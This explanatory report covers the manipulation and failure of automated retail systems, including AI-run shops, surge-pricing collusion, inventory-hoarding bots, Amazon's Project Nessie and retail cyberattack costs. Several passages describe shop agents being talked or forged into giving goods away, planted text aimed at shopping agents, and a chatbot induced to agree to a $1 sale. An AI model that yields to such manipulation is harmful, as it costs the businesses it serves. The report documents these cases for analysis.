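Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. In April 2026 it launched Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where a Claude-based agent called Luna handles pricing, stock, hiring and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The shop soon had too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). By September its original $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. The SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) attributes the loss to unappealing stock and revenue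 far below the cost of running the AI. The only dishonesty described in that account was by a human employee, whom Luna fired partly for charging snacks to the store's credit card.

At a café in Stockholm, another Andon Labs agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, also quotes the company's account that the agent tried to stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling by ordering 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches.

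It isn't clear how much humans check these agents' decisions. In the post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claims to have approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without prior human approval, but the SFGate reporter wrote that humans still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. In Project Vend, Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no payment interface, so a human had to make each purchase. Human approval can stop a bad order, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from cutting the price of goods already on the shelf.

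### Are newer models harder to fool?

Newer models seem harder to fool, although the evidence is limited. In the newsroom, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 both ended up giving everything away, but Sonnet 3.7 accepted a fake rule in a chat message, while Sonnet 4.5 resisted until Long produced forged documents.

Sonnet 4.5 also resisted almost all the planted text in the Microsoft simulation. The results most likely differ because the simulated businesses could plant text only in a fixed description, while the journalists could see what failed, try something else and keep going for days. A test with fixed attacks may therefore make an agent look safer than it would be with persistent customers.

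Newer models are better at running a simulated shop. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of running a vending business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that the simulation includes adversarial suppliers, so a good score probably requires some resistance to bad deals. But the score also depends on pricing, stock control and many other factors.

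Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, said in June 2026 that the AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office was doing about as well as humans could (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Part of that improvement may have come from employees getting tired of pressing the agent for deals, which Anthropic had already noticed during the second phase.

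The published accounts of the 2026 shops mostly describe poor buying decisions, so they offer little evidence of how current models would handle a determined liar. The agents are also getting access to more tools. In September 2026, Andon Labs released a research preview of Pion, an agent for running whole companies, with access to their email, phone, banking and web browser.

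## Have pricing and stock systems been manipulated in practice?

People have manipulated live pricing and booking systems, but the best-documented cases come from ride-hailing and airlines. The evidence from retail is weaker. It includes a US government allegation against Amazon that has not gone to trial, security research in which outsiders rewrote electronic price labels, and surveys of what managers believe.

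### Drivers who logged off together

In 2019 a local television station reported that Uber and Lyft drivers were creating their own price surges at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. According to WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, 120 to 150 drivers waited in a car park there for the evening rush. Several times a night, drivers turned off their apps together for a minute or two. Because no cars appeared to be available, the software added a surge fee, and the drivers logged back in to collect it.

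Uber and Lyft drivers at a Virginia airport used input manipulation to raise surge prices. They falsified one live input, the number of cars available, using a button that every driver has. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) reports that one driver said they did this five minutes before a plane landed, and that the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19.

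The drivers described the scheme anonymously on camera and blamed low pay. An informal drivers' union didn't deny it. Uber said the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed and that it had technical safeguards against it. Lyft said drivers who did it could lose access to the platform. In their statements, neither company denied that it had happened at the airport.

The practice was at least two years old by then. In 2017 the University of Warwick described a study by Möhlmann, Henfridsson and Zalmanson, who interviewed drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 posts from an online drivers' forum. In the posts, they found drivers organising a mass switch-off. When one driver warned that Uber would find out, another replied that the company already knew because it happened every week.

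A driver who logs off alone may simply lose a customer. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) show why in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, using a game between two drivers. Suppose the drivers are waiting for an average of 1.5 customers, the normal fare is $20, and the surge fee rises to $20 if both go offline. With one driver offline, the paper's formula gives a fare of $26.67. The table shows the first driver's expected earnings.

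| | Second driver stays online | Second driver goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| First driver stays online | $15.00 | $26.67 |
| First driver goes offline | $13.33 | $30.00 |

With 1.5 customers, the first driver earns most by doing whatever the second does, whether that is staying online or going offline, so it helps if they sit in the same car park and agree when to log off. With 1.8 customers, a driver earns more by going offline whatever the other does. Drivers have less reason to go offline if high fares put passengers off.

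Schröder and colleagues also looked for signs of the scheme in Uber's prices. Over less than four weeks in 2019, they recorded about 28 million price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas. At Reagan National, the surge fee jumped repeatedly during the evening even though journey times were steady. The jumps did not appear to correlate with the number of seats on arriving planes, which the researchers used to estimate demand. This pattern supports the drivers' story but fits less well with the claim that they timed the surges to landings. Perhaps planes landed so often in the evening that the exact timing hardly mattered.

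Prices followed similar patterns in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. Schröder and colleagues think drivers probably caused those surges too, but acknowledge that the patterns don't prove it. The companies don't publish how many drivers are online, and without that number a burst of real demand can look much like a switch-off.

The researchers also doubt that limiting the surge fee, the response at Reagan National, works. A limit could even backfire where passengers are very sensitive to price, presumably because a smaller surge deters fewer of them and makes it less risky for drivers to log off.

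The paper suggests that the same incentives should exist in other industries. But the trick works only if sellers can withdraw and restore their supply within minutes at no cost, and a kettle supplier can't do that to a shop that already has 90 kettles in its warehouse. In online retail, shoppers can make stock seem to disappear more easily than suppliers can.

### Bots that hold goods without buying them

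Many websites reserve an item when a customer puts it in a basket or starts a booking. In inventory hoarding, also called denial of inventory, an attacker uses this feature to tie up stock without paying for it. When one reservation expires, the attacker makes another.

Suppose bots hold 60 of the retailer's 90 kettles. The website shows 30 available, and what happens next depends on how the retailer has set up its software:

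- Pricing software that treats low stock as a sign of strong demand will raise the price.
- Pricing software that follows completed sales may cut the price, because fewer real customers can buy.
- Ordering software that counts only the available kettles will order 140 instead of 80 to reach its target of 170. When the bots let go, the shop will have 60 too many.
- If the bots hold all 90, the missed sales will make the next forecast too low.

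A manager watching revenue may not recognise any of this as an attack. *What Is Denial of Inventory?*, a guide by the bot-protection vendor CaptchaFox, points out that the attacker profits from sales that don't happen, which are hard to see on a sales dashboard.

The best measurements come from Amadeus, a company that runs airline booking systems. *When Features Gets Exploited*, by Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues, describes attacks on three unnamed airlines that hold a seat for 30 minutes to several hours before the customer has to pay.

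In May 2022, attackers repeatedly reserved seats on a single flight, mostly in groups of six. The airline operated hundreds of flights a week and most of its bookings were for one or two people, yet the attack visibly changed the mix of group sizes across the whole airline. The researchers think the attackers avoided the maximum group size because such bookings are rare and might have set off an alarm.

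Amadeus limited bookings to four passengers, and the attackers switched to groups of four. It then blocked requests based on browser and device details, but the attackers changed those details every 5.3 hours on average. The attackers stopped two days before departure. Chiapponi and colleagues say that later attackers started with small groups, which blend in better with ordinary bookings.

The other two attacks were easier to recognise. In October 2024, every fraudulent booking at one airline listed the same first passenger, with a birthdate that changed systematically. In December 2024, someone held seats at another airline using a fixed set of names in different orders, sometimes with small spelling mistakes. The mistakes suggested that a person was typing the names by hand, probably to keep particular seats free. The usual bot alerts don't detect bookings made by hand.

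These are confirmed cases of deliberate stock manipulation, reported by the company that defended against them. The evidence that hoarders also manipulate prices is weaker. Chiapponi and colleagues write that some attackers hold cheap fares to force a price drop before making a real purchase, but they measured bookings, not fares. They also don't give a motive for the 2022 attack. It ended two days before departure, which would suit either someone hoping to buy the released seats cheaply or a competitor that wanted the plane to leave half empty.

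Shops probably face less risk from a single attack than airlines do, because a shop can usually restock kettles and sell them next week, while a flight has a fixed number of seats that become worthless at take-off. Concert tickets, limited-edition trainers and food close to its expiry date are more like airline seats.

### Price scraping

Scraping means using software to collect information from web pages automatically. Chiapponi and colleagues list its common uses as including reselling the data, analysing competitors and reverse-engineering a website's algorithms. A rival that scrapes a shop's prices to work out its pricing rule is carrying out a form of model extraction.

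For example, a rival could record the price of a kettle every hour at its own shop, the retailer's and two others. After a week it would have 168 sets of prices, which it could use to estimate which shop the retailer follows, how quickly the retailer reacts and how far it undercuts. But the rival can learn only from prices that shops actually charge. If no shop goes below $24, the records won't show that the retailer has a price floor of $22. To find the floor, the rival has to cut its own price and watch how the retailer responds.

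Scraping is common, but good measurements are scarce. Kasada's *How Web Scraping Bots Disrupt Dynamic Pricing for Retailers* reports that scraping made up 68% of bad bot traffic on Cyber Monday 2024, nearly three times the share of the next most common threat. Kasada sells software that blocks scrapers. Its figure is a share of bad bot traffic, not of all traffic, and it doesn't show how many scrapers were trying to copy a pricing rule, since price-comparison services scrape shops too.

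Scrapers can also corrupt data by accident. Suppose 150 of 500 human visitors buy the kettle, a purchase rate of 30%. If the retailer's software counts 100 scraper visits as human, the rate falls to 25%, and a model trained on that data may estimate that the price is too high. Kasada lists distorted analytics as one harm of scraping, but gives no example of a retailer whose prices changed as a result.

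Websites' terms of service usually forbid scraping, but the law is less clear, and Chiapponi and colleagues note that some companies have lost court cases against scrapers. A retailer may therefore have trouble stopping a rival from scraping its prices, even if it can prove that the rival is doing so.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accuses Amazon of studying how rivals reacted to its prices and using what it learned to raise them. The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, and more of the complaint became public later that year.

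Insurance Journal (2023) reported that, according to the complaint, Amazon began testing the algorithm in 2010 to see whether other online shops tracked its prices. The finished system, code-named Project Nessie, allegedly raised prices on products where Amazon predicted that other shops would follow, and kept them up once the others had done so. GeekWire quotes the FTC as saying that Amazon called the project "an incredible success".

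The FTC says Amazon itself estimated the extra profit at $334 million in 2018 and more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018. Books contributed nearly $57 million of the 2018 total, according to Publishers Weekly (2023). In its complaint, the FTC also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off during periods of outside scrutiny and then back on.

Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. In a statement published in Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*, Amazon spokesman Tim Doyle said the tool was meant to stop the company's price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. He said the project ran for a few years on some products, didn't work as intended, and ended several years ago.

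Amazon's explanation describes a real problem. Prices can spiral down, just as the price of a book about flies spiralled up to $23.7 million. But software that stops a downward spiral would mostly return prices to their earlier level, whereas the FTC alleges that Nessie raised prices that rivals weren't forcing down. Records of prices before and after each intervention could show which account is closer to the truth.

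If the FTC is right, the early tests resemble model extraction and the later price rises resemble the attacks that Rocher and colleagues simulated. An important difference from a fake listing is that Amazon really charged the prices that its rivals' software copied. Exploiting a pricing algorithm is hard to distinguish from ordinary price leadership, and the court may not need to make the distinction in those terms.

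In 2024, Judge John Chun in Seattle let the FTC's lawsuit go ahead but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). Law360 reported in March 2025 that New Jersey and Pennsylvania had permanently lost their claims over the price-raising project. In December 2025, Chun scheduled the trial for March 29, 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025).

On October 16, 2026, Amazon asked Chun to dismiss part of the case, according to *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, an Action Network campaign page that opposes the request. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that both sides answered each other's pretrial requests on November 25 and that their replies are due on December 23. Chun will decide the case without a jury.

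The trial may start later than March. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute between Amazon and the FTC over whether to keep that date, after a California judge called a January start for another Amazon trial unrealistic.

Nessie is only part of the lawsuit. Rhodes reports that the FTC and the states blame Amazon's pricing rules for more than $11 billion a year in higher prices. Much of that argument concerns rules that allegedly punish independent sellers for offering lower prices on other websites, so the figure isn't an estimate of what Nessie cost shoppers.

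### Electronic shelf labels

The security company SEC Consult reported that electronic shelf labels from a common Chinese brand didn't check who was sending them updates, so its researchers could change any label within radio range to show whatever they wanted. An attacker could also record a genuine update and replay it later to bring back an old price, without understanding how the system worked.

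The flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2022-45914 Detail*, mentions changed retail prices as a possible result, along with disruption to a hospital storeroom that uses the same kind of label. In its advisory, SEC Consult told users to urge the manufacturer to fix the problem, which suggests that no fix was available at the time.

Biell, Karstedt and Wissel later examined electronic shelf-label systems from two manufacturers and found weaknesses in the labels' management software, passwords and online services. it4sec reports in *Hacking electronic shelf labels* that they changed the prices on a local shop's labels, but the checkout still charged the right price.

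The labels in that test only displayed a price that the shop stored elsewhere, which limits what an attacker can gain. Someone who changed a label from $28 to $18 would still have to pay $28 or dispute the price with the cashier. An attacker who wants to embarrass a shop or extort money from it could do more harm, because staff would have to check thousands of labels and deal with angry customers.

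False labels could also mislead a pricing model without changing anything in its database. If the label shows $18 and the checkout charges $28, shoppers who don't notice the difference will buy more kettles than they would at $28. The model will record those sales at $28 and overestimate what people will pay. None of these researchers tested that, and complaints at the checkout would probably end the attack before it had much effect.

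### What retail managers believe

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, surveyed 3,400 senior technology and networking leaders, including 292 in retail, and published the results in June 2026. Among the retail respondents, 78% said that over the past year AI had given attackers more ways in, and 68% said AI adoption had created new security blind spots, according to Digital Commerce 360.

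These answers show what managers believe, not how often attacks happen. The questions covered AI in general, so a respondent could have been thinking about a customer-service chatbot or an employee who pasted private data into one. Cisco also benefits commercially if retailers worry about security. Still, a manager who reports blind spots is admitting that the company might miss an attack.

### Would anyone find out about a poisoned model?

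None of these cases involved poisoning a retailer's pricing or forecasting model, and the confirmed poisoning attacks in the NIST taxonomy also come from outside retail. But a successful attack on a retailer could easily stay hidden.

A retailer might not notice an attack. False purchases and refusals look like ordinary changes in taste, and Naveiro's gradual attack got past a monitor. Staff who do notice a strange price or order may naturally blame a bug, a typing error or a bad forecast. Once they have corrected the number, they may have little reason to ask whether someone caused the mistake on purpose.

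Intent is also hard to prove. A shopper who fills a basket and leaves may be a bot, a reseller or a customer who was interrupted. Chiapponi and colleagues describe how hard it is to show that requests from different addresses and devices belong together and serve only to exploit a website. Amadeus recognised two of the attacks it faced because the attackers kept reusing passenger names, but a fake shopper who only browses doesn't have to give a name.

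Manipulation is harder for outsiders to detect because they can't see the data. Zalmanson, one of the researchers who studied Uber drivers, told Youn that only Uber could detect artificial surges with near certainty. A researcher can track a shop's prices from its website but can't see the sales, basket holds and stock counts that would explain them.

A retailer that discovers an attack has reasons to keep quiet. Publicity could show others how to do the same and draw attention to automated pricing, which many shoppers already dislike. Data breach laws generally require companies to report the loss of personal information, but manipulating a price doesn't expose any. A victim of adversarial collusion may even be earning more than it did before the attack.

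The better-known cases came to light in unusual ways. The airport drivers explained their scheme to a television crew because they wanted to talk about their pay. The Nessie allegations came from a government lawsuit that was at first heavily redacted. Amadeus published its cases itself but left out the airlines' names. Public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems), depend largely on cases that someone has already made public, so a lack of retail cases in them would be weak evidence that retailers are safe.

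## What does it cost a retailer when these systems fail?

Nearly all published cost figures come from outages, when software stops and the empty shelves are obvious. A subtle error, such as an order that is slightly too small every week, produces no such figure because the retailer may never notice it, so its cost has to be estimated.

The outages described here were caused by availability attacks, in which criminals stopped the software or caused the company to switch it off. There is no public evidence that they altered a forecast or a price.

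### Blue Yonder

Blue Yonder sells software for forecasting, restocking, managing warehouses and scheduling staff. On November 21, 2024, a week before Thanksgiving, ransomware disrupted the computers where it hosted this software for some customers.

The British supermarket chain Morrisons lost the use of its warehouse system for fresh food and switched to a backup process, but deliveries to its shops still suffered. Starbucks managers had to record their employees' hours by hand. Sainsbury's, another British supermarket, had its service back within days, while Blue Yonder was still restoring other customers' systems in December. Morrisons said the incident hurt its Christmas trading, but there is no reliable public figure for the total losses of Blue Yonder's customers.

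Blue Yonder is known for forecasting, but the failures at Morrisons and Starbucks involved warehouse and rota software, and an accurate forecast is little help to a retailer that can't find the goods in its warehouse.

### Marks and Spencer

In April 2025, a cyberattack hit the food and clothing retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S). M&S disconnected its warehouse management systems, which halted online orders, click and collect, and ordering in shops, according to its *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025). The shops stayed open, and staff did the forecasting, ordering and replenishment by hand. M&S had finished introducing a new system for these jobs in its food business in the previous financial year.

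M&S's food results are the closest thing to a public measurement of the value of automated stock allocation. Food sales rose by 7.8% in the half-year, but the operating margin fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. At the old margin, sales of £4.53 billion would have earned about £231 million instead of £89 million. A new packaging charge explains £24.5 million of the £142 million gap, and wages and taxes also rose. But M&S attributes most of the fall in margin to markdowns and waste caused by allocating stock manually while trying to keep shelves full and protect suppliers.

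M&S also lost clothing and homeware sales. It suspended online clothing orders for nearly two months and click and collect for nearly four, RTÉ reported. The division's online sales fell by 42.9% over the half-year, compared with 3.4% in shops.

The damage lasted much longer than the outage. By November 2025 M&S had recovered practically all its operational systems, but its *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) describes a "long tail" of poor availability and unsold seasonal stock. Clothing and homeware sales grew by 0.2% in the second half of the year, yet the division's profit was roughly £67 million lower than a year earlier, partly because M&S had to clear clothes that had missed their season.

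According to the accounts, the direct cost of the incident was £131.3 million, of which £109.3 million was spent on the immediate response and restoring systems. Most of the rest was spent on legal and other professional help. Insurers paid £100 million.

The lost trade is harder to isolate. In May 2025 M&S warned that the attack could reduce its annual operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other measures, according to *Marks & Spencer’s first-half profit declines 55% after cyberattack disruption*. Its adjusted profit before tax, which leaves out the £131.3 million, eventually fell by £210 million, or £310 million without the insurance money. The £310 million fall is close to the forecast, but it also reflects higher taxes and changes in other parts of the business.

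### The Co-op and United Natural Foods

The Co-op, a member-owned British food retailer, was attacked at about the same time as M&S. It restricted its systems to contain the intruders, which disrupted stock ordering and left gaps on the shelves. It gave priority to shops in remote communities and began restoring its ordering systems in mid-May.

Co-op (2026) estimates that the attack directly reduced its 2025 revenue by £285 million and its profit by £107 million. The lost profit consists of £86 million in lost margin and £21 million in one-off costs, according to the company's unaudited results. Its underlying operating result fell by £166 million, from a profit of £131 million to a loss of £35 million, and would have fallen by £80 million without the attack.

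Retail Gazette's *Co-op boss steps down as retailer posts loss after cyber attack* reports that some customers changed their shopping habits, which affected transactions throughout the year, long after the ordering system was working again. The Co-op's direct estimate may not include all of this effect, since its results list lost trading momentum separately.

United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American grocery wholesaler, is the main distributor to Whole Foods. On June 5, 2025, it discovered intruders in its network and shut down parts of it, so it could not fill or deliver orders normally. Staff used manual workarounds while shelves emptied at some of the shops it supplied. By late June, UNFI had restored its main systems for electronic ordering and invoicing.

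In July the company estimated that the attack would reduce its annual sales by $350 million to $400 million. It expected adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, to fall by $40 million to $50 million. Shops ran short through no fault of their own, and their forecasting and ordering software may have worked perfectly throughout.

### October and November 2026

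On October 11, 2026, Ahold Delhaize, which owns the Dutch supermarket chain Albert Heijn, switched off some of its systems after detecting suspicious activity. Ahold Delhaize (2026) later confirmed that the activity was malicious and said the shutdown affected most of its chains in Europe and the United States. All its shops stayed open.

Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Albert Heijn and sister chains abroad hit by likely cyberattack* that work stopped completely at some of Albert Heijn's six distribution centres in the Netherlands. The Dutch broadcaster RTL Z saw an email asking suppliers to deliver only to the Zaandam centre, in agreed time slots, but the company didn't confirm this. Albert Heijn expected fruit, vegetables and other fresh produce to be the hardest to find.

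Online orders at Albert Heijn were down for 11 days, according to trend.at's *Hacker-Angriff kostet Supermarkt-Riesen Ahold Millionen* (2026). Albert Heijn's parent company, Ahold Delhaize, contained most of the disruption within two weeks, but on November 4 it was still working to restore normal operations. *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250m in lost sales* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company expected to lose €200 million to €250 million in sales and €75 million to €100 million in operating profit that quarter, plus the cost of repairs.

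Empty shelves and panic buying also distort the sales record, so a retailer has to correct or exclude the affected weeks before it relies on automatic orders again.

In November, The Container Store, an American chain that sells storage products, also had to restore its website and other systems after a security incident, according to *The Container Store is back online after cybersecurity incident* (Jansen, 2026).

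The attacks on European supermarket refrigeration that autumn hit equipment, not forecasting models. On the same weekend as the Albert Heijn shutdown, hackers remotely defrosted refrigeration systems at hundreds of French supermarkets, which had to throw away food. *European Retail Firms Confirm Cyber Incidents* (Poireault, 2026) puts the losses in the hundreds of thousands of euros. Ahold Delhaize said it saw no reason to connect the two attacks, although a later wave hit its Belgian chain, Delhaize. *US government aims to prevent cyberattacks on refrigeration systems* (Bigora, 2026) reports that US agencies responded by urging businesses to protect internet-connected refrigeration systems.

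Spoiled food can still cause an ordering mistake if the stock record goes on listing it.

### Why a lost sale costs so much

Three of the companies have estimated both their lost sales and their lost profit. The profit figures in the table exclude the cost of repairing systems.

| Company | Lost sales | Lost profit | Profit lost per unit of lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-op | £285m | £86m | £0.30 |
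| UNFI | $350m–$400m | $40m–$50m | $0.11–$0.13 |
| Ahold Delhaize | €200m–€250m | €75m–€100m | €0.38–€0.40 |

Ahold Delhaize normally earns an operating profit of about four cents per euro of sales, but each euro of lost sales reduced its profit by roughly ten times that amount. During an outage, a supermarket saves the cost of the goods it doesn't sell but still pays most of its rent and wages, and some of the fresh food it has already bought goes to waste. UNFI's ratio of lost profit to lost sales is lower, probably because wholesalers mark up goods less than retailers do.

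M&S, the Co-op, UNFI and Ahold Delhaize all switched off or disconnected systems themselves to limit the damage. An attacker can therefore stop a retailer's ordering without reaching the ordering software. These shutdowns make it hard to say how much of the cost the attackers caused directly, but leaving the systems running could have been worse.

### When prices fall to a penny

A wrong price can cost a small seller a lot of money within an hour. On the evening of December 12, 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress, a Northern Irish repricing tool, cut many Amazon sellers' prices to a penny, and bargain hunters quickly spotted them. Amazon said it cancelled most of the orders, but its warehouses had already dispatched some, and individual sellers reported losses in the tens of thousands of pounds.

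Pricing failures lose a retailer more money when the goods are expensive. If the retailer in the kettle example sold all 90 of its kettles, which cost it $20 each, for a penny apiece, it would lose about $1,800, not counting postage. At its normal price of $28, it makes $8 per kettle, so it would have to sell another 225 to recover the loss.

The American shoe retailer Zappos had a similar accident in May 2010. A mistake in its pricing engine capped every price on its discount site, 6pm.com, at $49.95 for about six hours. Zappos honoured the orders and put its loss at more than $1.6 million.

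Both cases were accidents. A single fault in shared repricing software affected many independent sellers at once, so an attacker who took over such a tool might be able to do the same.

### When must a retailer honour a mistaken price?

In English law, a price on a shelf or website is usually an invitation to make an offer, and the customer makes the offer by trying to buy. The shop can refuse the offer at any point before accepting it. Many online shops' terms say that they accept only when they dispatch the goods, which gives them time to cancel.

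Once a shop accepts an order, it normally has to honour the price, unless the buyer knew it was a mistake. Courts can infer this knowledge when the error is obvious. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, a 2004 Singapore decision upheld on appeal, six buyers ordered 1,606 laser printers at S$66 each instead of S$3,854. The court found that they knew about the mistake, so the seller did not have to fill the orders.

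A retailer is therefore more likely to have to honor a slightly wrong price than an absurd one. A buyer could easily believe that a $28 kettle is on sale for $21, but not for 28 cents. Resellers who push a pricing model's price down by a few dollars could probably keep the kettles they bought unless the retailer could prove that they had deceived it.

Automated buyers complicate the test because software doesn't have beliefs about whether a price is a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a program that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at an exchange. The court looked at the programmer's knowledge and beliefs, and the majority found that the programmer hadn't known of a mistake that would cancel the trades. By that reasoning, a reseller who wrote a bot to exploit pricing errors would have a weaker claim than one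 whose bot bought the cheapest kettle.

A company may also have to pay for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information its chatbot had given about a bereavement discount. The passenger had relied on the answer in good faith, unlike the user who told a car dealer's chatbot to agree to a $1 sale.

Some consumer laws compensate shoppers when the checkout charges more than the label. In Michigan, a shopper overcharged by a scanner can claim the difference plus a bonus of ten times that amount, with the bonus capped at $5. If a kettle's label showed $18 and the checkout charged $28, the shop could owe $15 on each kettle.

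### What a quiet error could cost

In the forecasting experiment described earlier, false sales records cut a supermarket's weekend order for one product by 20 units. Suppose customers would have bought all 20, none of them chose another product instead, and each sale would have earned the supermarket £2. The supermarket would lose £40. If the same thing happened to 200 products in 500 supermarkets, the chain would lose £4 million in a weekend.

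That is an upper limit on the lost margin. With the demand pattern used earlier, the average loss would be about £22 per product in each shop, or £2.2 million across the chain, because even the correct order would sometimes leave a few units unsold. If half the disappointed customers bought something equally profitable instead, the loss would be smaller still.

The illustration also assumes that the error affects 100,000 separate orders, so an attacker would have to corrupt a data feed or forecasting model that all the shops share. The same error in one product would cost the chain at most £20,000 across 500 shops, and in one shop it would cost £40, a loss few attackers would go to the trouble of causing.

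A forecast error can have other costs, some of which arise only when the order is too large. The figures in the table are invented but plausible.

| Cost | Assumption | Per product, shop and weekend | Across the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed sales | 20 units short, with a £2 margin | £40 | £4.0m |
| Lost customers | One shopper takes a £30 basket elsewhere, at a 30% margin | £9 | £0.9m |
| Waste | 20 units too many, which cost £3 each and end up in the bin | £60 | £6.0m |
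| Compensation to suppliers | The retailer cancels 20 units that cost £2 each to make | £40 | £4.0m |

These costs can't all be added together. An order can't be both too small and too large, and a retailer that cancels surplus units doesn't have to throw them away. A shopper who finds several products missing may leave only once, so the estimate for lost customers is probably too high for a single weekend, though it could be too low if that shopper never comes back.

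Britain's Groceries Supply Code of Practice, which binds the largest grocers, generally requires a retailer to compensate a supplier for costs caused by the retailer's forecasting errors. Exceptions include forecasts that the retailer made in good faith, with due care and after consulting the supplier. A retailer that had ignored warnings about its sales data might struggle to show due care.

Suppliers can also face penalties when these systems fail, because large retailers often charge them for late or incomplete deliveries. If a retailer's false forecast leads a supplier to make too little, and the retailer then raises its order at short notice, the supplier may be charged for a shortage the retailer caused.

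An undetected error costing £4 million a weekend would take about 22 weekends to match the £86 million in margin that the Co-op lost. At the average loss of £2.2 million, it would take 39. A chain might well notice before then, but M&S's food results show that poor stock decisions can greatly reduce profit while sales are growing. A retailer whose forecast had been corrupted without its knowledge would also have to work out why its margin had fallen, which M&S already knew.

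### Pricing law and trust

In the United States, the main legal argument about pricing software is over personalised prices. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. State bills in 2026 proposed further limits, including bans on grocers using personal data to set prices, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy on personalised prices.

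These measures address what a retailer does on purpose, so they would often not cover a price distorted by a rival's false listing. It is less clear whether they apply when false shopping data causes a model to set higher prices for some groups of customers than for others. The attacker caused the difference, but the retailer chose to use personal data and showed customers the price.

A retailer may lose customers who are suspicious of its pricing, even if it has broken no law. Durbin and D'Innocenzio report that shoppers are angry and confused about high-tech pricing. Shoppers can see that an outage is an emergency, and M&S says its customers stayed loyal through one. But a shopper who pays more than a neighbour can't tell whether the cause was an attack, a bug or a deliberate policy, and the retailer may not be able to prove which it was unless it has kept the data behind each price.

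## How do retailers catch a wrong price?

One simple way to catch a wrong price is to flag any price several standard deviations from the product's past average. Walmart found that this raised too many false alarms, because online prices often change a lot for legitimate reasons. Its engineers have described two more complex systems, one from 2019 for goods that Walmart sells itself and one from 2023 for goods that independent sellers offer on its website. Walmart may have changed or replaced both since then.

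### Walmart's own prices

The 2019 system handled more than a million price updates and 100,000 cost updates a day, according to Ramakrishnan and colleagues. It checked each price against the costs and competing prices that the pricing software used. It also took account of promotions, stock, multipack sizes and the change in price since the day before.

The simplest model in the system compares five figures, such as the selling price, with the product's cost. Each figure gets a score:

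score = ((ln(figure / cost) − usual value) / standard deviation)²

The usual value and standard deviation come from other products in the same department. Because of the logarithm, a ratio that is double the usual value is as suspicious as a ratio that is half of it. The model adds the five scores and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

Suppose the kettle costs $20 and sells for $28, its average past price is also $28, and a rival charges $29. In its department, the logarithm of price divided by cost is usually 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.15. With the correct cost, ln(28/20) is 0.34, which is normal. If someone enters the cost as $2, ln(28/2) is 2.64, about 15 standard deviations too high, and the score is 233. The table shows three of the five scores.

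| | Selling price | Rival's price | Average past price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct data | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Rival's $29 recorded as $2.90 | 0.01 | 231 | 0.01 | 231 |
| Cost of $20 entered as $2 | 233 | 240 | 233 | 706 |

Reviewers can also use the pattern of scores to find the likely cause. If only one score is high, the figure with that score is probably wrong. If several are high, the cost is the most likely error because every ratio includes it. In that case, the system also lists any figure that still looks normal relative to the cost, since a figure that fits a wrong cost is probably wrong too.

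Walmart tested this model and four others on 1,068,000 product records, of which 1,068 contained known errors.

| Model | How it works | Errors found | Alarms that were right | Time per live check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian naive Bayes | Adds up the ratio scores | 23% | 29% | 0.09 ms |
| Autoencoder | Flags records that a neural network reconstructs badly | 55% | 66% | 0.93 ms |
| Isolation forest | Flags records that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest | 58% | 76% | 30 ms |
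| Random forest | Combines many decision trees trained on known errors | 94% | 94% | 216 ms |
| Gradient boosting | Adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the earlier ones | 96% | 93% | 0.17 ms |

In round numbers, the ratio model found 250 errors and raised 600 false alarms, while gradient boosting found 1,025 and raised 80. The two best models were trained on about 1,000 labelled errors much like those in the test, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that these models may miss errors unlike those in their training data. The test also left out normal products with extreme prices or costs, which probably made the errors easier to spot.

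Walmart nevertheless used the weakest model, the ratio model, for live checks. Each check had to take well under a millisecond, because Walmart had millions of updates and had to decide whether to block a price before customers saw it. Gradient boosting was also fast enough in the test, but unlike the ratio model, it needed labelled errors, and Walmart had few when it started. For a slower daily check of the whole catalogue, Walmart combined the ratio model with the random forest.

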